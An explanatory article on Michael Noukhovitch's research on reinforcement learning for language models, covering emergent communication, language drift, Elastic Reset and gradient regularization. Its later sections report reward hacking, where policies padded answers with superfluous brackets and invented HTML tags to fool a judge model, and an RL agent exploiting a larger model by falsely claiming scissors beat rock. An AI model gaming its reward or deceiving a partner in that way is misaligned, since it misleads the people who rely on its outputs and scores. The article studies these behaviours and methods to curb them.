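# Michael Noukhovitch: career and research on reinforcement learning for language models

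## Education, internships and collaborators

Michael Noukhovitch is a machine-learning researcher at Mila, an artificial intelligence institute in Montreal, and a doctoral candidate at the Université de Montréal. They work mainly on reinforcement learning (RL) for language models, the programs behind chatbots. In RL, a program generates responses, each response is given a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. When the reward represents human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant.

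Noukhovitch is the first author of papers on Elastic Reset and asynchronous RLHF. Elastic Reset limits the damage that RL does to a model's other abilities. Asynchronous RLHF shortens training by having the model write new responses while it learns from older ones. Noukhovitch also led one part of the RL work on Olmo 3, an open language model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025. Their earlier papers were mostly about how artificial agents learn to communicate when their interests conflict.

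### From Waterloo to Montreal

Noukhovitch completed a bachelor's degree in software engineering at the University of Waterloo in 2017, with an exchange term at Lund University in Sweden, and finished a master's at the Université de Montréal in 2019. The master's thesis, *Emerging Communication between Competitive Agents*, is dated 2020. Noukhovitch had worked on this subject since at least 2018, when they and Aaron Courville, a deep-learning researcher at Mila, wrote a workshop paper on agents whose interests only partly align. Courville now supervises Noukhovitch's doctorate. In June 2026 Noukhovitch's home page still described them as a PhD candidate, and as of December 2026 there is no public notice of a defence, a doctoral thesis or a new post.

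### Research posts

Noukhovitch did engineering and data work before moving into research, with internships at the Canadian government, Watrhub (wastewater data), Yelp, Premise (crowd-sourced economic data) and Google Research. The main source for the research posts that followed is Noukhovitch's home page, which gives a year for only one of them but appears to list them from latest to earliest.

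At Mila, Noukhovitch was a research intern with Yoshua Bengio, the institute's founder, and worked on training neural networks with neurons that output either 0 or 1 at random. Backpropagation, the usual training method, calculates how a small change in each connection would change the network's error. It fails at these neurons because their output cannot change by a small amount. Noukhovitch applied ideas for getting around this problem to word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) and to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another learns to distinguish it from real data. Generating text poses a similar problem because a model either picks a given word or does not, and RL is one way to train a model that makes such choices.

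Noukhovitch worked at Element AI, then a Montreal start-up, with Dzmitry Bahdanau and Harm de Vries on text-to-SQL, which turns questions in ordinary language into database queries. The job included fine-tuning early language models, or training them further for a particular task. In 2019 Noukhovitch was also scientist in residence at NextAI, an accelerator for young companies, and advised its Montreal cohort on machine learning for problems ranging from supply chains to dental records.

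Two later posts led towards Noukhovitch's present work. As a research intern at Meta AI, they worked with Douwe Kiela on fine-tuning language models for translation and interaction, and on scaling this to larger models. As a visiting researcher at ServiceNow, the software company that bought Element AI, Noukhovitch worked with Issam Laradji on making RLHF more robust and on dialogue state tracking, which means recording what a user wants as a conversation goes on. ServiceNow AI Research's list of Noukhovitch's publications includes two 2022 workshop papers with Laradji and Courville, one of them also with Kiela. Both papers concern language drift, the loss of fluency, meaning or other abilities when a model trains towards a narrow reward.

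Noukhovitch's most recent listed position is a research internship at Ai2 with Nathan Lambert. They helped build the software infrastructure for training Olmo 3 and led its RL-Zero effort to create a fully open benchmark for RL on reasoning tasks. In October 2025, a month before its release, they gave a talk on Olmo 3 to Ai2's language team.

### Research goal and public statements

Noukhovitch describes their research goal as finding out how language can be used efficiently and effectively for "complex interactions with humans and AI". Their other listed interests include competitive multi-agent games and the efficiency of language models. Their Mila profile lists AI alignment, deep learning, natural language processing, RL and representation learning as research topics. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. The abstract of the Elastic Reset paper describes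 RLHF as "a prominent method for alignment".

Noukhovitch has made no known public statement on AI risk or governance. The talks listed on their home page are technical. They presented asynchronous RLHF at least five times between November 2024 and June 2025, including to a safety reading group at the University of Toronto, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the research arm of the AI company Cohere. In July 2025 they taught a summer school in Armenia how modern language models are trained, and included a coding exercise on RL.

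### Collaborators

Noukhovitch's home page lists 21 papers, including the master's thesis. Courville co-wrote twelve of them, more than any other collaborator, and Samuel Lavoie co-wrote five. Most of the other collaborators worked on a single project or on two closely related ones. Three of the papers below were still under review in June 2026.

| Subject | Main co-authors | Date |
|---|---|---|
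| Communication between competing agents | Courville, Travis LaCroix, Angeliki Lazaridou | 2018–2021 |
| Communication through contrastive learning | Yat Long Lo, Biswa Sengupta, Jakob Foerster | 2024 |
| Language drift and Elastic Reset | Courville, Lavoie, Laradji, Kiela, Florian Strub | 2022–2023 |
| Implementation and speed of RLHF | Courville, Shengyi Huang, Arian Hosseini, Sophie Xhonneux, Rishabh Agarwal | 2024–2025 |
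| Olmo 3 | Lambert and the Olmo team | 2025 |
| Cooperation between language-model agents | Courville, D. Piche, M. Muqeeth, Milad Aghajohari, J. Duque | Under review |
| Gradient regularization against reward hacking (high scores without the intended behaviour) | J. Ackermann, T. Ishida, M. Sugiyama | Under review |
| Filtering data in asynchronous RL | H. Honari, R. C. Castanyer, M. Przystupa, P. S. Castro, G. Berseth | Under review |

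In addition to the asynchronous method, Huang worked with Noukhovitch, Hosseini and three others on a 2024 study of the many small implementation choices that RLHF depends on. The study used the summarization of Reddit posts as its test case. Noukhovitch has done similar work on TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, correcting the code for two common RL algorithms.

The work on cooperation returns to the subject of the master's thesis, now with language models as the agents. According to the abstract on Mila's page for Aghajohari, language-model agents that were initially inclined to cooperate became opportunistic under standard RL. The team then adapted an algorithm that accounts for how the other agents learn.

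The *Noukhovitch, Michael* page on ML Anthology, an index of conference papers, also lists a 2024 workshop paper that is missing from the home page. Xhonneux is the first author of the paper, *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, with no further training.

### Work outside the main line

Noukhovitch and ten co-authors wrote Oríon (2018), Mila's software for choosing hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. *CHOPT* (2018), a paper on a competing tool, describes Oríon as focused mainly on version control for experiments. In 2019 Noukhovitch, Bahdanau, Shikhar Murty and others studied what a neural network needs in order to handle new combinations of familiar elements, an ability called systematic generalization. In 2021 Max Schwarzer, Noukhovitch and colleagues pretrained networks on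 exploratory play without rewards and, according to the paper's abstract, approached human-level performance on a benchmark that allows little practice on each Atari game. Noukhovitch also worked with Lavoie and Courville to develop Discrete Latent Codes (2025), which represent an image as a sequence of separate symbols. An image generator can combine the codes of different pictures to produce kinds of image absent from its training data.

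### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In RL, the model is the *policy*, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The *reward* r(x, y) is a single number for the response. Training makes responses with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. Nobody has to write the ideal response in advance, so the method is useful when people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can specify one.

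Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first need a model that can follow a user's request, which they usually get by training on demonstrations, or examples of prompts with good responses. Next, they ask people to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and use these comparisons to train a *reward model* that scores responses. In the last step, the language model, called the *policy*, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm updates the policy. Lambert notes that training on demonstrations teaches the model to predict particular tokens, whereas RLHF works on complete responses and also teaches the model which kinds to avoid.

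The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the choices people made.

The resulting score is only an estimate of what people want. Lambert calls it "at best a proxy objective". If annotators tended to choose longer answers, the reward model may score length itself, and a policy trained hard against it will learn to pad its answers. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one. This removes the reward model's errors, but it only works for tasks with checkable results, and a policy can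 still exploit a flawed check.

To keep the policy from drifting too far in pursuit of an imperfect score, developers commonly subtract a cost for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the policy as it stood before RL began. The objective is then

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single prompt, it is the sum, over all possible responses, of π(y|x) × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the models π and π_ref give identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The developers choose β, the weight of the penalty.

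Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a long one and a short one. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and the reward model scores the long answer 1 and the short answer 0.

| Probability of the long answer | Average reward | KL | Objective with β = 0.5 | Objective with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

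Without a penalty, the best policy would always give the long answer. With β at 0.5, always giving it scores worse than giving it nine times out of ten, and the exact optimum is about 88%. With β at 0.1, the penalty is too weak to matter much, and the optimum is above 99.9%. In general, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The penalty is the same whether the long answer is better or merely longer, so a large β slows useful learning as well as harmful drift, and a small β does little to prevent the drift.

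Training is *on-policy* when the responses come from the current policy, and *off-policy* when they come from an earlier version or another source. Suppose a model wrote a batch of answers when it gave long answers 50% of the time, and it now gives them 90% of the time. The batch contains too many short answers to represent the model's current behavior. One correction weights each answer by its current probability divided by its old one, which is 1.8 for a long answer and 0.2 for a short one. As the two versions diverge, the weights become more extreme, and a few responses can dominate the update.

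On-policy training avoids this problem, but it usually alternates between generating responses and learning from them. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as the dominant one for RLHF and as computationally inefficient. The paper proposes an alternative that is off-policy but still *online*, meaning that the model keeps generating new responses throughout training. *Offline* methods learn from a fixed collection of responses, which takes less computation but gives the model no feedback on its newer responses.

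## From communication between competing agents to language drift

Noukhovitch's master's thesis is about whether artificial agents can learn to signal to each other when their interests partly conflict. Courville and Bengio co-supervised it, according to Noukhovitch's Mila profile. The thesis is in the field of emergent communication, the study of how agents trained on a task come to use signals that initially had no meaning.

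Noukhovitch (2019) introduces the field with a two-player game in *Emergent Communication*, a blog post written alongside the thesis. The sender sees a triangle, a square or a pentagon and sends one of three symbols. The receiver sees only the symbol and guesses the shape, and both players earn a reward if the guess is right. Over many rounds of RL, they can settle on a code, and any code with a different symbol for each shape works equally well.

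These two players win or lose together, but people with competing interests, such as a buyer and a seller, also tell each other useful things. Machine-learning researchers who had tried to train competing agents to communicate with standard RL had reported only failures.

### The circular game

Noukhovitch, LaCroix, Lazaridou and Courville took up the problem in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), a paper at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents. They used a sender-receiver game on a circle, where the experimenter can set the degree of conflict. Each round has four steps:

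1. The sender sees its own target, a point on the circle. The receiver sees no target.
2. The sender transmits a message.
3. The receiver reads the message and picks a point on the circle.
4. Each agent incurs a loss that grows with the distance between that point and its own target.

The receiver's target always lies a fixed angle, called the *bias*, away from the sender's. At a bias of 0 degrees, the agents share a target and have no conflict. At 180 degrees, the targets are opposite each other, so moving the guess closer to one moves it further from the other.

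With a bias of 60 degrees, the sender's target might be at 100 and the receiver's at 160. Each player's loss is the shorter distance around the circle from its target to the receiver's choice. If the message fully discloses the sender's target, the receiver picks 160, so it loses 0 and the sender loses 60. Without any information, the receiver can only guess and each player loses 90 on average, so both gain from disclosure. The sender's loss under full disclosure always equals the bias, so its gain shrinks as the bias grows and disappears at 90 degrees. At 120 degrees, the sender would lose 30 more from full disclosure than from an uninformed guess.

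Honesty is unstable even below 90 degrees. A receiver that assumes the sender is honest adds 60 to whatever the sender reports. If the sender's target is 100 but it reports 40, the receiver picks 100 and loses 60. The receiver can learn to add 120 instead, but the sender can then shift its reports again. Two agents learning this way may not keep a usable code.

In the experiments, agents trained with standard learning algorithms communicated even when they were partly in competition, and the amount of communication was proportional to the degree of cooperation in the game. Standard algorithms can therefore produce communication between competing agents, despite the earlier failures.

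### Communication and manipulation

A competitive game also makes communication harder to measure. For cooperative games, the 2019 post recommends a test from Ryan Lowe and colleagues, which is to run the same game with and without a message channel and see whether the agents earn more with it. When agents compete, one may earn more at the other's expense. For example, at a bias of 120 degrees, a sender that successfully misreports its target cuts its own loss from 90 to 0 but raises the receiver's from 90 to 120. The 2021 paper separates manipulation from communication and extends the earlier measures to competitive games.

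The paper then applies this distinction to a negotiation game in which two agents divide a set of items. In 2018, Kris Cao and colleagues had found that agents each pursuing their own reward did not learn to communicate in this game. Noukhovitch and his co-authors found that communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it. When they slightly modified the game, competing agents did communicate. The earlier failure was therefore at least partly due to the game, which had given one side too little reason to communicate.

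### What small games leave out

The codes that emerge from such games differ greatly from human language. A message about a point on a circle needs no grammar and can refer only to what the game rewards. In *Emergent Communication at Scale* (2022), Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues note that neural networks usually solve simple signalling games with degenerate codes that lack core properties of human language. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) adds that the agents differ from people in their learning biases and in how they match signals to meanings.

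Richer settings can produce communication somewhat closer to human language. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), agents that foraged together developed signals with several hallmarks of natural language, including compositionality, the building of complex messages from simpler parts. Those agents were cooperating, however, so the result is little evidence about language under competition. In his post, Noukhovitch claims only that the field's simplified games can test how features of human language could have arisen. The circular game supports a conclusion about incentives, but it is not a model of how people talk.

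Noukhovitch returned to emergent communication in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2024), written with Lo, Sengupta and Foerster. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent related inputs similarly and unrelated inputs differently, and the paper applies it to messages between agents.

### Language drift

A pretrained language model begins with a language that people understand, and the difficulty is keeping it. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues used RL to train two language models to negotiate with each other, and the models' English turned into a code that people could not interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela called this *language drift* in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019). It happens because the reward measures only task success, so the models can use any wording that succeeds. Courville and Strub were already working on the problem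 with Lu, Singhal and colleagues. Their paper *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) proposed periodically training a fresh copy of the model to imitate another.

Noukhovitch's two workshop papers of 2022 connect this problem to their earlier work. The first, *Competition exacerbates Language Drift*, appeared at a workshop of the Joint Conference on Language Evolution in Kanazawa, Japan, and its title states its thesis. The circular game suggests one reason to expect this. A sender that gains from misleading its partner has an incentive to use words in unusual ways, which gives the partner an incentive to stop taking them literally.

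The second paper, *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, by Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, is a more direct step towards RLHF. It uses the Translation Game, devised by Lee, Cho and Kiela, in which a sender model translates French into English and a receiver model translates that English into German. Both models first learn from ordinary translations, then train together on pairs of French and German sentences, with no correct English to copy. The German output measures success at the task. Because the intermediate message should be English, the researchers can also measure how far it has drifted by comparing it with a human translation.

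To limit the drift, the team added a KL penalty to the sender's training. Instead of a fixed starting model, the reference was a moving average of the sender's own parameters, updated at each step by

average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current parameters

When η is close to 1, the average follows the sender slowly. The penalty therefore discourages sudden changes without tying the sender permanently to its starting point.

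The table gives the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human reference. A fall in the English score indicates drift.

| Training method | English (sender) | German (task) |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 32.6 | 18.0 |
| Sender frozen, receiver trained | 32.6 | 25.1 |
| RL with no protection against drift | 30.0 | 30.3 |
| Reward for fluent English | 31.5 | 30.2 |
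| Continued practice on the original translations | 32.9 | 28.5 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 27.7 | 24.3 |
| KL penalty with moving average | 32.6 | 29.8 |

The KL penalty removed the measured drift but lowered the task score by half a point. It had the highest combined score, though it beat the fluency reward by only 0.7 points, and adding the two scores assumes that a point of English counts as much as a point of German. The team found a similar pattern with Transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

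Plain RL did much better than its reputation suggested. It lost 2.6 BLEU points in English here, against 14.8 in the experiments of Lee, Cho and Kiela. The two teams calculated BLEU differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Noukhovitch and colleagues also point out that earlier researchers had kept training after the task score levelled off, which added drift and brought little benefit. Seeded iterated learning did worse than plain RL. The team worked with the method's developers for many months and still could not reproduce its success in their setup.

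They also argued that researchers had measured drift only in the sender's language and had overlooked "receiver drift", the loss of the receiver's ability to understand ordinary English. A flight-booking system, for example, has to understand its users' English but may never need to write any. The team therefore gave the trained receivers real English sentences and scored their German translations. Even under plain RL, the receivers had generally learned the sender's altered English without forgetting ordinary English.

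RLHF puts the same pressure on the policy that the Translation Game puts on the sender. A reward model's score takes the place of the German translation score, and the policy can raise it with wording that people find unnatural or at the expense of abilities the score does not cover. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human feedback, Long Ouyang and colleagues used a remedy similar to the continued practice in the Translation Game, mixing in some of the model's original training objective. Unlike the receiver, which learns along with the sender, a reward model usually stays fixed during RL, so it cannot develop a private code with the policy. Noukhovitch turned to this setting with Elastic Reset the following year.

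### Language models in social dilemmas

Noukhovitch returned to competition between agents as the fifth of six authors on *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025). The paper is about social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Noukhovitch's home page listed it as under review in June 2026. The paper includes the line "Reviewed on OpenReview", which the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* prints on accepted papers, but it doesn't name a journal or conference.

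Earlier researchers had found that small networks trained by ordinary RL tend to become selfish in such games. The team trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three games, and all of them ended up playing greedily, even though language models learn human social norms from text and their later training.

The team designed one of the games, Trust-and-Split, to make conversation useful. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, then both simultaneously propose how many coins to take. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to them. At the end of each round, both players see the hands and proposals, so they can catch a lie and respond to it in later rounds.

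If both players always ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 per player per round. If they are honest about their hands and let the player with the winning hand take all ten, the average is 50. Ordinary RL led to the first outcome, with the models telling the truth about their hands but still asking for all the coins.

Rewarding both agents for their combined total produces cooperation, but the resulting agents are easy to exploit. The team instead adapted *Advantage Alignment*, a method that Juan Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary RL reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment adds a term that includes the other agent's advantage, A₂. At round t, the weight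 on agent 1's action is

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × (sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) × A₁(k))

The sum measures how well the game has gone for agent 1 so far, with recent rounds counting more because the discount factor γ is below 1. The developers set the strength of the added term, β. For example, if β and γ are both 1, a concession might lose agent 1 one point and gain agent 2 three. If the sum is +2, the weight is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, and training makes the concession more likely. If the sum is −2, the weight is −7, and training makes it less likely. The agent therefore learns to return good treatment and to withhold favors after bad treatment.

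The team trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, with eight random seeds. The average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split were:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
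| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment recovered most of the benefit of cooperation and lost little to greedy opponents. It also took some advantage of partners that always cooperated, so it was not entirely fair.

Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to beat a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent began to profit after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agents found no profitable way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

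During training, though not afterward, each agent's update depends on the other's advantages. This information is easy to share when one team trains both agents, but much harder when the agents belong to rival companies. Training was also unreliable, with two of the eight seeds still ending in greedy play. When the team tried the same settings on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and the model's output became malformed.

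## Limiting drift and reward hacking: Elastic Reset and gradient regularization

In their 2022 work on language drift, Noukhovitch and their co-authors used a moving average of the policy's parameters as the reference model for a KL penalty. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, a NeurIPS 2023 paper by Noukhovitch, Lavoie, Strub and Courville, instead leaves the reward unchanged and periodically resets the policy to a moving average of its parameters.

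### How Elastic Reset works

Elastic Reset keeps three sets of parameters: the policy being trained, a fixed copy of the starting model, and a moving average that starts as another copy of that model. After each policy update, the average moves slightly towards the policy. Its new value is η times its old value plus (1 − η) times the policy's parameters, the same formula as in 2022.

Every n steps, the algorithm makes two replacements, in this order:

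1. policy ← average
2. average ← starting model

The first replacement undoes part of the drift because the average lags behind the policy. Resetting the policy to the starting model would remove all the drift, but also everything the policy had learned. The second replacement keeps the average from following the policy further from the starting model with each cycle.

Many RL algorithms also train a value function, a network that predicts how much reward the policy will earn. Elastic Reset does not reset this network, so the policy resumes training each time with predictions that are already well developed. According to the paper's abstract, the policy recovers quickly and reaches a higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps.

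How far a reset moves the policy depends on the decay rate η. After n updates, the starting model makes up ηⁿ of the average. With η at 0.99, that share is 37% after 100 updates and under 1% after 500, so the average mostly covers the last 100 or so updates. One experiment used this decay rate but reset the policy only every 23,000 steps. If the average changed at every step, the starting model's share would have fallen to about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ by then, and a reset would only have returned the policy to roughly where it had been 100 steps earlier.

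That is hard to reconcile with the sharp fall in drift the team observed. The numbers would fit if the code updated the average much less often than the policy. Updating it once every 230 steps, for example, would leave the starting model with a 37% share. Alternatively, averaging the most recent parameters may have reduced drift by cancelling out noise in individual updates. In that case, the starting model would matter less to the method than the algorithm suggests.

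### Comparing reward at equal drift

That experiment was the Translation Game from the 2022 work, where a low score for the intermediate English again indicates drift.

| Training method | German (task), BLEU | English (fluency), BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset scored 0.3 points lower than the KL penalty on the task but 5.5 points higher on English. The absolute scores differ from those in the 2022 experiments, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful.

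Final scores like these depend on when the researchers stop training. Reward and drift tend to rise together, so a method can reach a higher reward just because it ran for longer, or show less drift because it learned less. The team therefore plotted reward against drift throughout training, with a curve for each method.

Suppose method A finishes with a reward of 0.80 and a drift of 10, while method B finishes with a reward of 0.75 and a drift of 4. The final scores alone are not enough to tell which is better. If A's curve shows a reward of only 0.65 at a drift of 4, B is better at that level of drift. A method whose curve lies above the other's throughout is better whatever balance of reward and drift a developer wants. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much drift the developer will accept.

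The second test was closer to RLHF. A language model continued film reviews from IMDB and earned a reward for positive sentiment. Elastic Reset scored 0.611 for sentiment, against 0.596 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), then a standard RL algorithm for RLHF. The error ranges overlap, so the final scores do not establish that Elastic Reset earns more reward, and the case for it on this task depends on the trade-off curve.

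The team also trained LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, to answer technical questions. The abstract describes the resulting chatbot as "more performant and more aligned". This experiment applied the method to a model of practical size, but one chatbot in one domain is limited evidence about RLHF in general.

### Resetting the reference model

Several later methods update the reference model without resetting the policy. Alexey Gorbatovski and colleagues did this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model, and Mingjie Liu and colleagues did it for RL on reasoning tasks. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba replace the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy, much as the 2022 workshop paper did.

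Noukhovitch returned to the subject with Johannes Ackermann, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann et al., 2026). They asked why moving the reference should help. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

A *reference reset* sets the reference model equal to the current policy. This leaves the policy unchanged but reduces the KL divergence to zero, and the penalty then discourages movement away from the new reference. Reference resets therefore let the policy move further from the starting model, whereas Elastic Reset pulls it back.

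In theory, this should be equivalent to using a weaker penalty. One stage of training ideally multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling, so k stages with a reset between each multiply it by exp(kr/β), the same as one stage with a penalty of β/k. In the earlier example, where a long answer is worth 1 and a short one 0, one stage with β at 0.5 gives the long answer 88% of the time. A reset and a second stage raise this to 98%, the same as a single stage with β at 0.25.

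In the experiments, however, reference resets worked better. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used the gold model to label comparisons, trained a smaller reward model on those labels, and trained the policy against the smaller model. They then scored the results with the gold model. For Pythia 1B, a small open language model, no fixed value of β matched reference resets. Gradually weakening the penalty helped, but not as much. The policies with and without resets scored similarly on the reward model they were trained against, but the policy with resets scored much higher on the gold model.

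The table shows how often the gold model rated a trained model's summary above the reference summary. The RL algorithm was a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which generates several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

| Training method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
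| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

With resets, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model overtook the 2.8-billion-parameter one trained without them. The larger Qwen model gained nothing, perhaps because it was already doing well with a fixed reference. Resets changed DPO's win rates by less than two points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this is because resets can help avoid a reward model's errors, and DPO has no reward model.

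### Why a sharp peak is suspect

They attribute the gains to how the reward changes around the policy. Two summaries that differ by a few words should usually be about equally good, so if the reward model scores them far apart, it is probably wrong about at least one. A policy at a sharp peak, where small changes lose a lot of reward, is likely to produce many such pairs, which makes the reward model inaccurate on the responses the policy writes.

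The paper makes this precise for pairs of responses within a distance δ of each other. It assumes that their true rewards differ by at most Lδ, where L limits how fast the true reward can change. A pair is *sharp* if the reward model's scores nevertheless differ by more than K, a threshold larger than Lδ. Then

excess loss ≥ 2 × (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × probability of a sharp pair

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a gap in scores into a preference. The excess loss is how much worse the reward model predicts preferences between the policy's responses than the true reward would. If Lδ is 0.5 and K is 2, people should prefer the better response of a sharp pair at most 62% of the time, but the reward model predicts at least 88%. If a tenth of all pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

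The inequality works in one direction only. Sharp pairs guarantee some error, but a reward model can also be wrong without them.

Measurements from the Pythia 1B run fit the explanation. After each reset, the gradient (the slope of the reward with respect to the model's parameters) grew while the reward climbed, then shrank once the reward levelled off. Sharpness, measured as the largest loss of reward among 32 small random changes to the parameters, fell as the gradient shrank, and so did the reward model's error. Continuing to train after the reward stops rising therefore seems to matter. Longer stages between resets generally gave better results but required many more steps.

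This is a correlation, and the paper also suggests that resets beat a gradually weakening penalty because each new reference keeps the policy near the good region that the previous stage found. The reset experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Penalizing the gradient

A more direct test is to penalize steep gradients without any resets. *Gradient regularization* replaces the KL penalty with a cost for the gradient's squared length:

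average reward − γ × ‖gradient‖²

The gradient is zero at the exact top of any peak, sharp or flat, but in practice noisy updates keep the policy moving around near the top. A small move on a sharp peak reaches a steep slope and incurs a large penalty, whereas the policy can move further on a flat peak with little penalty.

Calculating this penalty's effect exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Ackermann and colleagues use a finite-difference estimate instead, which needs only one extra gradient:

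1. Compute the gradient g₁ of the training loss (roughly, the negative of the reward) at the current parameters φ.
2. Move temporarily to φ + εg₁, with ε at 0.001, and compute the gradient g₂ there.
3. Return to φ and update the model using g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

If the slope hardly changes over the small step, g₁ and g₂ are almost equal and the correction is negligible. If the slope changes quickly, the correction is large and steers the policy towards parameters where the gradient is smaller.

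Strictly, the second gradient should use new responses from the temporarily altered model. Reusing the old ones saves nearly half the running time, and it also gave the best result in a small test with one random seed. With this reuse, gradient regularization adds little time. In experiments on mathematics problems, it lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

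### Tests against reward hacking

The first comparison used AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and also judged the trained policies against reference responses. The table gives the win rates for Qwen 2.5 models.

| Training method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
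| RL without regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every size, though it led the KL penalty by only 1.6 points on the two smaller models. The team ran the whole process three times for the 1.5B model, training a new reward model each time. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all three runs, but results varied more between runs than between methods. The KL penalty's win rate, for example, ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%. In the run with the most accurate reward model, reference resets beat gradient regularization, 42.4% to 40.2%. That fits the theory, since a more accurate reward model leaves less error for gradient regularization to avoid.

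The clearest case of reward hacking came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A small Qwen model saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without regularization, policies learned to get higher scores by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, while their accuracy fell. The team repeated the test, replacing the judge model with a simple rule that compared answers. The table gives the policies' true accuracy on new problems.

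| Training method | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Training against the judge without regularization cut the 1.5B model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. The gradient grew as the hacking began, as the theory predicts. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and gradient regularization left the model 12 points more accurate than the KL penalty did. That margin may overstate the method's advantage, because the team reused penalty strengths from the RLHF work instead of tuning them for these experiments. The 0.5B figures are averages over three random seeds, but the 1.5B figures have no reported spread.

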